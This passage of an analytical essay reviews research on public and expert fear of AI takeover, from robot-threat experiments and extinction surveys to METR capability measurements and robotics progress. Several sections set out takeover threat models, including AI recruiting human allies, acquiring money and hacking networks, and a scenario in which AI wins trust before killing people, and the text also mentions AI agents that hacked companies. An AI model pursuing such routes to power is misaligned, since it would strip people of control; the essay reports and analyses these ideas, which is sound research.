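People who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the other (correlation 0.65), but a person can have one fear without the other. A translator might expect software to take her job but not feel any less human. Neither score measures fear of a takeover. The realistic scale averages answers about jobs with answers about safety, so someone who expects robots to cause mass unemployment could score fairly high without expecting them to attack anyone.

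People also mention identity without being asked about it. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which 900 people commented freely on videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that robots would threaten human relations and identity, and many feared that people would use robots for evil.

### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat, had more negative attitudes to robots, and opposed robotics research more.

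The two threat scores statistically accounted for some of this opposition, and the realistic score often accounted for more of it. This part of the finding is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not how threatened people felt. People who already disliked robotics may simply have agreed with every unflattering statement about it.

The treatment also combined ordinary autonomy with the ability to disregard commands, so the experiment can't show which of the two bothered people. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way around a room, but its owner doesn't expect it to refuse an order. Being able to refuse is much closer to loss of control than to ordinary autonomy.

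In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) varied a robot's autonomy without suggesting that it might disobey. They gave 163 German students a description of VIVA, a child-sized home robot. In the low-autonomy version, VIVA waits for its owner to say its name and ask for music. In the high-autonomy version, it notices its owner's nod, says hello and suggests some music. The more autonomous VIVA did not prompt more negative thoughts (an average of 3.45 per person, against 3.64), and students rated it more likeable (5.18 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale). They also reported slightly more mixed feelings about it, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how comfortable each student was with technology.

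The robot, the country and the questions all differed from those in the video experiment, so this isn't a failed replication of it. The students also barely noticed the treatment, rating VIVA's autonomy at 4.55 in one group and 4.18 in the other, although the gap had been almost two points in a pretest of the texts on other students. Still, the two results suggest that people mind a robot's disobedience more than its initiative. A better test would vary disobedience and initiative separately in a single experiment.

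Stapels and Eyssel also asked the students to list what they liked and disliked about having VIVA at home. About a quarter of the negative entries concerned privacy, and one in seven concerned becoming dependent on the robot. Fewer than one in twenty-five were classed as realistic threats, a category that included the danger of the robot "becoming autonomous". Most students don't seem to have been thinking about a takeover, even though half had just read about a robot that acts on its own.

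### Robots that look human

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost but not quite human. He thought they then feel a strong aversion to it, and like it again only when they can't tell it from a person. Researchers call this dip the uncanny valley and still argue about whether it exists. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) reports a clear uncanny valley among 72 participants who looked at pictures of 60 robots and people.

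*The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* explains that in uncanny valley studies, researchers typically ask how likeable or eerie something is. The answers measure aversion, which is different from fear of a takeover, since people can find a wax figure very eerie without expecting it to seize power.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues therefore measured threat instead. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute film, styled as a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes that was built to look like its engineer, or NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. In half the films, the robot and the narrator claimed that such robots could outperform people at tasks like weight-lifting, tennis and chess. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these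 things.

| Robot in the film | Claim about its ability | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Humanoid | Outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Viewers found robots more threatening only when the robot they saw both had a human face and supposedly outperformed people. When both robots supposedly outperformed people, the android scored about half a standard deviation higher than the humanoid on realistic threat and 0.6 higher on identity threat, which psychologists would call medium-sized effects. Viewers of that android were also less willing to support robotics research, at 5.12 out of 10 compared with 5.85. When the humanoid supposedly outperformed people at everything, viewers found robots no more threatening than when it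 was only said to be able to do the tasks.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that films about androids fighting humans may explain the result, and Stapels and Eyssel write that such films clearly influence attitudes to robots. But neither team varied whether people had seen such a film. To test whether fiction causes the fear, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or a thriller without robots, then question both groups again some weeks later.

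Results from one android may also not apply to all androids. Something specific to Geminoid, such as the way it moves its head, may have unsettled people. Other researchers can't easily check this because, as *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points out, the field lacks material for independent replications. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) did replicate part of the explanation in three studies with pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. The feeling that robots blur the line between people and machines again statistically explained some of the effect of a humanlike appearance.

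A more recent set of studies in China gives less reason to expect people to reject humanlike machines. In *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, Yan (2026) showed 178 people pictures of robots as prospective teammates. Those who saw the more humanlike set thought the robots less competent but were about as willing to work with them. In five other studies, Yan used words or imagination to encourage people to see an AI teammate as humanlike, for instance by giving it a human name. This made people more willing to collaborate in four of the five.

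In the picture study, people who felt that robots threatened human uniqueness reacted worse to the humanlike set. However, Yan measured this feeling only after asking about willingness to collaborate, so the feeling may have resulted from their reluctance rather than caused it.

### Robot videos and meeting a robot

Many people have watched Boston Dynamics' robots online. In *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel showed each of 160 people one clip of the company's humanoid Atlas, its dog-like Spot or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. In some of the Atlas and Spot clips, a person hit or obstructed the robot as it performed a task.

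On a nine-point scale of discomfort with robots, people who had watched Spot, a mechanical dog, open a door averaged 4.64, compared with 4.22 for Atlas, a humanoid, and 3.13 for the Roomba. The gap between Spot and Atlas is small, but both were clearly above the Roomba. The researchers had expected Atlas to disturb people most, but a robot evidently doesn't have to look human to be unsettling.

The clips showed physical robots, but they also changed people's opinions of AI. People had higher hopes for AI after watching Spot (5.49 out of 7) or Atlas (5.31) than after watching the Roomba (4.85). Their combined score for concerns about AI did not differ significantly between the clips. The paper's reported statistics for that score are inconsistent, although the effect size fits the non-significant result.

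When Küster and colleagues analyzed each concern separately, people who had watched a video of Spot or Atlas worried more about AI displacing jobs. They also worried more about losing control of AI and about AI killing people in war, but both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the study tested nine separate hopes and fears, these two results are weak evidence that a robot video makes people fear losing control.

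The Roomba is an imperfect comparison because it is more familiar as well as less capable. Küster and colleagues think a Roomba would have caused much more discomfort twenty years earlier, and they cite work suggesting that people grow more comfortable with a robot after repeated interactions. If so, contact should reduce at least some kinds of fear.

*Persistence of the uncanny valley* (2015) reports on 58 people who interacted with a robot in person several times. How eerie they found the robot had almost no correlation with how much they liked it (−0.13), so someone could become fond of a robot and still find it creepy. With so few people, though, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.1.

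Even if contact with robots makes people less afraid of them, it may not reduce the fear of a takeover. Meeting a harmless robot teaches someone little about whether AI software might escape from a laboratory. Experiments with robots also can't explain why Annenberg's heavy AI users were less worried. To test whether using AI reduces worry, researchers would have to ask a random half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for a month or two and then compare their views with those of the other half.

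### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

People who want more attention for AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, often complain that warnings about extinction distract from them. The paper *Big bang, low bar*, which answers this complaint, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called extinction warnings "fearmongering narratives". If these warnings do distract the public, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about present harms.

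Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not in style.

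The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. Not every experiment included every question.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in scale points, with p-values in brackets. Each p-value is the probability that chance would produce an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four p-values below the usual limit of 0.05, so the table uses their p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

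| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (under 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (0.01); +0.31 on a 10-point scale (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (under 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 10-point scale (0.56) |
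| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not reported | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (0.37) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not reported | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (0.051) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (0.67) |

Extinction headlines made AI seem about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from such harm. Perhaps the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general. In the third experiment, the effect on perceived immediate harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

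The best evidence for a distraction effect is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A real effect of that size should also have appeared in the larger third experiment, but there the rating rose slightly. The range of effects compatible with the third experiment, calculated from its unadjusted p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

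Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their text than in their title, and write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the post makes a fair point about bias. Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she probably wasn't trying to defend people who worry about them.

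Participants thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, which is reasonable, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same. Taken literally, a catastrophe for humanity would be no worse than misinformation or bias. Many participants probably had only a rough sense of what they were rating, which is a reason for caution about the ratings.

The experiments also took place in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026. At the time, a headline about AI escaping human control described something hypothetical, and people's answers about existential risks clustered separately from their answers about immediate ones. A headline about the hack would involve both kinds of risk, because the hack did immediate harm and also gave people reason to fear worse.

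In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction from AI have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the answer. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worried more about immediate harms, whatever they had read.

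These results don't settle whether the complaint about distraction holds for institutions. Participants can rate two dangers as both high, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction occurs in funding, regulation and the choice of which experts to consult.

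*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that two things can rise together without one causing the other. Investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew after ChatGPT came out, and ChatGPT may have caused both. It also concedes that extinction talk could distract people if that talk is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down present harms. Researchers could look for distraction in institutions by comparing research grants, news coverage and draft laws on AI's present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which came out six months earlier.

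## Expert surveys and the dispute over whether a takeover would need robots

People who study or build AI have better grounds for an opinion about a takeover than most people who answer polls. But many of these experts earn their living from the technology, and nobody has practice predicting a takeover, because one has never happened.

### The same questions for experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences. The table combines results from that report and two of its chapters, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* and *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

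| What people thought | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 18% | 46% |
| AI would do a better job than people of driving passengers | 19% | 51% |
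| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The experts were much less worried, but one in five of them still thought major harm likely, and about a third took neither side. "Major harm to humans" is a broad phrase that covers a terrorist attack as well as a takeover. The last two rows are odd beside the others, because the public expected more harm from AI than the experts did but had a lower opinion of its driving. That makes more sense if people mostly fear machines that work badly or are misused than if they fear machines that outperform them.

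Nobody knows exactly who counts as an AI expert, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match a known population. The results therefore depend heavily on who replied. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women. At universities, 60% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

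The gap between experts and the public also varies with the survey. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, asked its own panel a similar question. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, almost the same share as in Pew's survey, but so did 42% of the public. Pew let people answer that good and bad would balance out or that they weren't sure, and about half the public chose one of those answers. The institute's public panelists, who regularly answer forecasting questions about AI, may also be unusually interested in it.

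### A 10% chance of what?

The best-known figures on extinction come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question in 2023, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

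AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The answers predate all the incidents of summer 2026.

This question comes closer to describing a takeover than most public polls do, because it includes an outcome in which people survive without power. But that outcome doesn't require machines to be in charge. If a dictator used AI to rule everyone else forever, a researcher could reasonably count that as permanent disempowerment of most of the species.

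In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower version of the question, about people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broad version, even though the broad version includes every outcome covered by the narrow one. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the result shows that mentioning loss of control can raise estimates. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents that year put the chance at 10% or more.

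Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing more generally and to the focus on speculative dangers over present ones such as discrimination. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He is right that they are not based on any record of past takeovers. They are still useful as a report of what researchers believe, and people who give a technology they build a one in ten chance of ruining humanity are probably at least a little worried.

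How worried researchers are also depends on the question. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. As with the American public, the fear may still be common even if few people mention it first.

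The 10% figure appears in several estimates that measure different things. The AI Impacts question has no deadline. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a panel of more than 270 experts who also arrived at 10%, but for a catastrophe within five years that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion, if nobody adds more safeguards. A computer failure could cost that much without killing anyone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models tended to give the same number when asked the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so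 their answers add little evidence.

### Who answered, and how far apart they are

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at one of six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, compared with 15% in 2023. Of the 1,489 who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower chance, to about 96%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Both extremes are absurd, but the replies alone can't rule them out, so any narrower estimate relies on an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

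A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post by Grace, who led the survey, guessed that unworried researchers would be less likely to open a survey like this, but acknowledged that the team had taken steps against the problem. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies publish less than they used to.

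That last gap matters because company researchers seem to take rapid progress more seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company staff about explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of that disagreement.

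Surveying people who are already interested in the subject has a much bigger effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* notes, so the interviews are a poor guide to how many people are afraid, though they help explain why.

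Even among those who replied to AI Impacts in 2024, a quarter put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. That seems right for precautions that sacrifice little, but it is less convincing for a long halt to development, which would sacrifice much more and so depends more on the size of the risk.

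Researchers who agree on the risk can still disagree about how fast AI should develop. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Support for slowing down may have grown after the summer, but the two surveys used different samples and questions.

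### Dates for thinking and dates for doing

The main expert surveys either combine capable software with capable robots or leave the robots out, so they don't show whether experts expect the software to arrive long before the robots. If experts did expect this, their forecasts would help settle how much a takeover without robots matters.

| Milestone | Median date | Does it include physical work? |
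|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (AI Impacts, 2024) | 2042 | Yes |
| Machines could do every occupation (AI Impacts, 2024) | 2098 | Yes |
| AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 2050 | No |

The dates for the first two milestones are 56 years apart, though they ought to be nearly the same, since a machine that outperforms people at every task can also do the tasks that make up an occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the same pattern in earlier rounds, when one group of researchers considered tasks and another considered labour. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of plumbers and nurses, but AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

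The third date is later than the first even though its milestone is narrower, so subtracting one from the other would imply that robots arrive before the software that runs them. Under the institute's high standard, AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it has. The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

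Experts on that panel disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. At least one of the short-term forecasts may prove too low. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

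Other forecasts also leave out physical work. FutureSearch, which tracks well-known AI forecasters, uses a definition limited to "purely cognitive labor". The summary of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three milestones with at least even odds of arriving by 2028: building a payment website, writing a convincing pop song and fine-tuning a language model. Pew's two answers about driving are the closest thing to a separate forecast for physical work. Half the experts already preferred AI as a driver in 2024, but driving requires less use of the hands than most other physical jobs.

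### Can software take power without hands?

In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking was far cleverer than any cat, but if the cat refused, he couldn't pick it up. Cegłowski argued that a superintelligent program on a server would have the same problem with people, and would have to persuade them to act for it.

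One reply is that an AI without a body could get people to act for it, just as Hawking could have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wrote that AI systems could get money, break into computer networks and recruit human allies, some of whom might not know whom they were working for. In his view, the systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

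Geoffrey Hinton also thinks AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that a future system might act through robots or through people it had persuaded. He said this fear doesn't concern current systems, and that he considers human misuse the greater risk in the next year or two. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, by contrast sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That would leave little time for robots to improve, so his warning makes most sense if software could cause that loss of control without them.

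Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it goes from causing trouble to staying in charge. Banks can freeze the accounts a program uses to pay people, and the people it recruits can change their minds or talk to the police. The program would also need many recruits in the right places at once. Human conspirators face the same difficulties and usually fail, though a few have taken over countries with fairly small groups of supporters. A coup succeeds when everyone else decides to go along with it, and it isn't obvious that soldiers and officials would go along with a machine.

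### Electricity, chips and repairs

Even if the software overcame all that, it would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, with electricity that people supply. Samuel Butler's machines treated humans kindly for a similar reason. This dependence is the best argument that slow progress in robotics is reassuring, and Denain and Rivière strengthen it by pointing out that somebody has to build every robot.

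An AI system would depend on people more urgently for some things than for others. If 5% of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about thirteen and a half years. The electricity supply would fail much sooner without people, because operators have to balance supply and demand constantly and storms bring down power lines. To keep running after getting rid of humanity, a system would therefore first need machines able to maintain a grid, which is far harder than crossing a room.

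Even very pessimistic writers accept this. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually kills almost everyone, the AI first wins people's trust and helps them build an economy full of robots. The robots arrive late in the story, and the AI turns on people only when it can manage without them.

An AI system could depend on people without obeying them. A dictator also depends on power-station workers, who mostly keep working because their own families need electricity. Switching off the grid to stop an AI system would immediately hurt hospitals and homes, so people might hesitate even if they all agreed that the system was dangerous. Dependence gives the system a reason to keep enough people alive, but no reason to let them decide anything, so it doesn't rule out a takeover.

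A system's need for people also protects them only if the system looks ahead. A badly designed system might cause a catastrophe without any plan for its own survival, just as a virus can kill the host it needs. Weak robotics is therefore fairly good evidence against machines replacing humanity soon and permanently. It is much weaker evidence against machines giving orders, and almost no evidence against a disaster that leaves nobody in charge.

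### Would clever software build the robots itself?

The reassurance would not last long if capable AI quickly solved robotics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Better AI could then design better robots and write the software to control them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this acceleration might continue outside the laboratory. AI first directs human workers, making them more productive. Robots then take over the manual work, including building more robots, so their number grows faster.

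How fast robots could spread depends on how long their population takes to double. Going from 100,000 robots to about 100 million takes ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. Intelligence can't remove the delays completely, because somebody still has to mine metal, pour concrete and test whether a new hand breaks after a thousand uses. Clever software can reduce the number of tests and run many at once, but it can't make a fatigue test on a real joint finish as quickly as a calculation.

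Even an explosion in software would probably leave a period in which machines could outthink people but still needed them for physical work. Disagreement about how long this period would last is mainly about factories, a subject on which AI researchers have no special expertise. The length matters because people could still refuse to cooperate during this period, though that would help only if they realized in time that they had something to refuse.

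### Handing over decisions without a revolt

If people lose control passively, by delegating one decision at a time to AI, they might never reach a point where they would refuse. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper led by Jan Kulveit and co-written by Krueger and several others, describes the mechanism. Governments serve people's interests partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If machines can do the work and generate the tax revenue, officials and managers lose a reason to care what ordinary people want, even if every machine follows its instructions. It may still be sensible for each firm to let AI make its decisions, because its competitors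 are doing the same.

People can take decisions back from AI. Voters can pass laws, customers can leave, and a company whose AI makes bad decisions will lose money. These checks work well when the harm is visible and somebody still knows how to do the job. They work less well after the company has dismissed the people who used to do it, or when anyone who gives up automation alone falls behind those who don't. Handing decisions to AI may become irreversible gradually, rather than on a particular day.

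In Pew's survey, 63% of American adults said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, while roughly half of the experts expected to trust it one day. But the question was about personal decisions, and the decisions discussed in the paper are mostly made by employers and governments, which can hand them to AI without waiting for the public to trust it.

Even without a revolt, robots matter because they affect how much bargaining power people keep. As long as an economy needs people to fix its pipes and care for its sick, those people can strike, and their governments have to listen to them. Office workers could lose that power to software alone, but plumbers and nurses would keep it until robots could do their jobs. Slow progress in robotics would therefore preserve some of people's influence.

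## Tests of capability: AI software against robots

How long plumbers and nurses keep their bargaining power depends on how far robots lag behind software and whether they are catching up. Software is much easier to test than robots, because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight and score most of them automatically.

### From four minutes to a working week

The best-known measurements of AI agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays experienced programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do timed tasks, then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time a person needs to do it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this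 measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* set to 1 for simplicity, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still be too unreliable to do fairly short tasks unsupervised.

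In METR's figures from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In the January figures, the horizon's doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

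The estimates become less certain as they get larger. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When it added Mythos Preview, it also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, since tasks can't show the limit of a model's ability once it completes nearly all of them.

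*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

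Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that those taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth just after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks on the chart, but later growth is still nearly as impressive as it looks.

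A bigger discount applies to real work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So the 50% horizon on this work was still only a few hours, when it was about a week on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do on the job, and that the gap is widening. He makes a good case about the present level, but success rates on OpenAI's tasks are still rising quickly, having at least doubled in seven months.

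METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, so either they overestimated or most of the extra work didn't speed up the company's progress. Outsiders can't easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

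### Fourteen jobs for a robot

No equivalent of METR's chart exists for robots. The closest thing is a set of grades that Rivière and Denain gave to 14 tasks in February 2026, based on whichever robot did each task best, humanoid or not.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research (robots have done only fragments of the task) | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
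| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; inspecting cables and pipes under water |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades consist mainly of getting from one place to another. The fourth, warehouse picking, requires handling objects, but it is a short task in a building that the owner can arrange around the robot. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that were useful to assess, not a representative sample, so the results don't show that robots can do two-fourteenths of all physical work.

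A robot demonstration can leave out much of the task. The robot that came closest to assembling furniture was at Berkeley. It held planks of a single type in position while a person drove in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics took a trash bag out of a building by elevator, at about a tenth of human speed, but it has only one arm and couldn't tie the bag.

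Robots have done better with laundry. The startup Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. A robot from another company, DYNA, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. The company's machines then folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months. DYNA's reliability is partly due to its choice of napkins and towels, which are flat, rectangular and much alike.

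### The Humanoid Olympics

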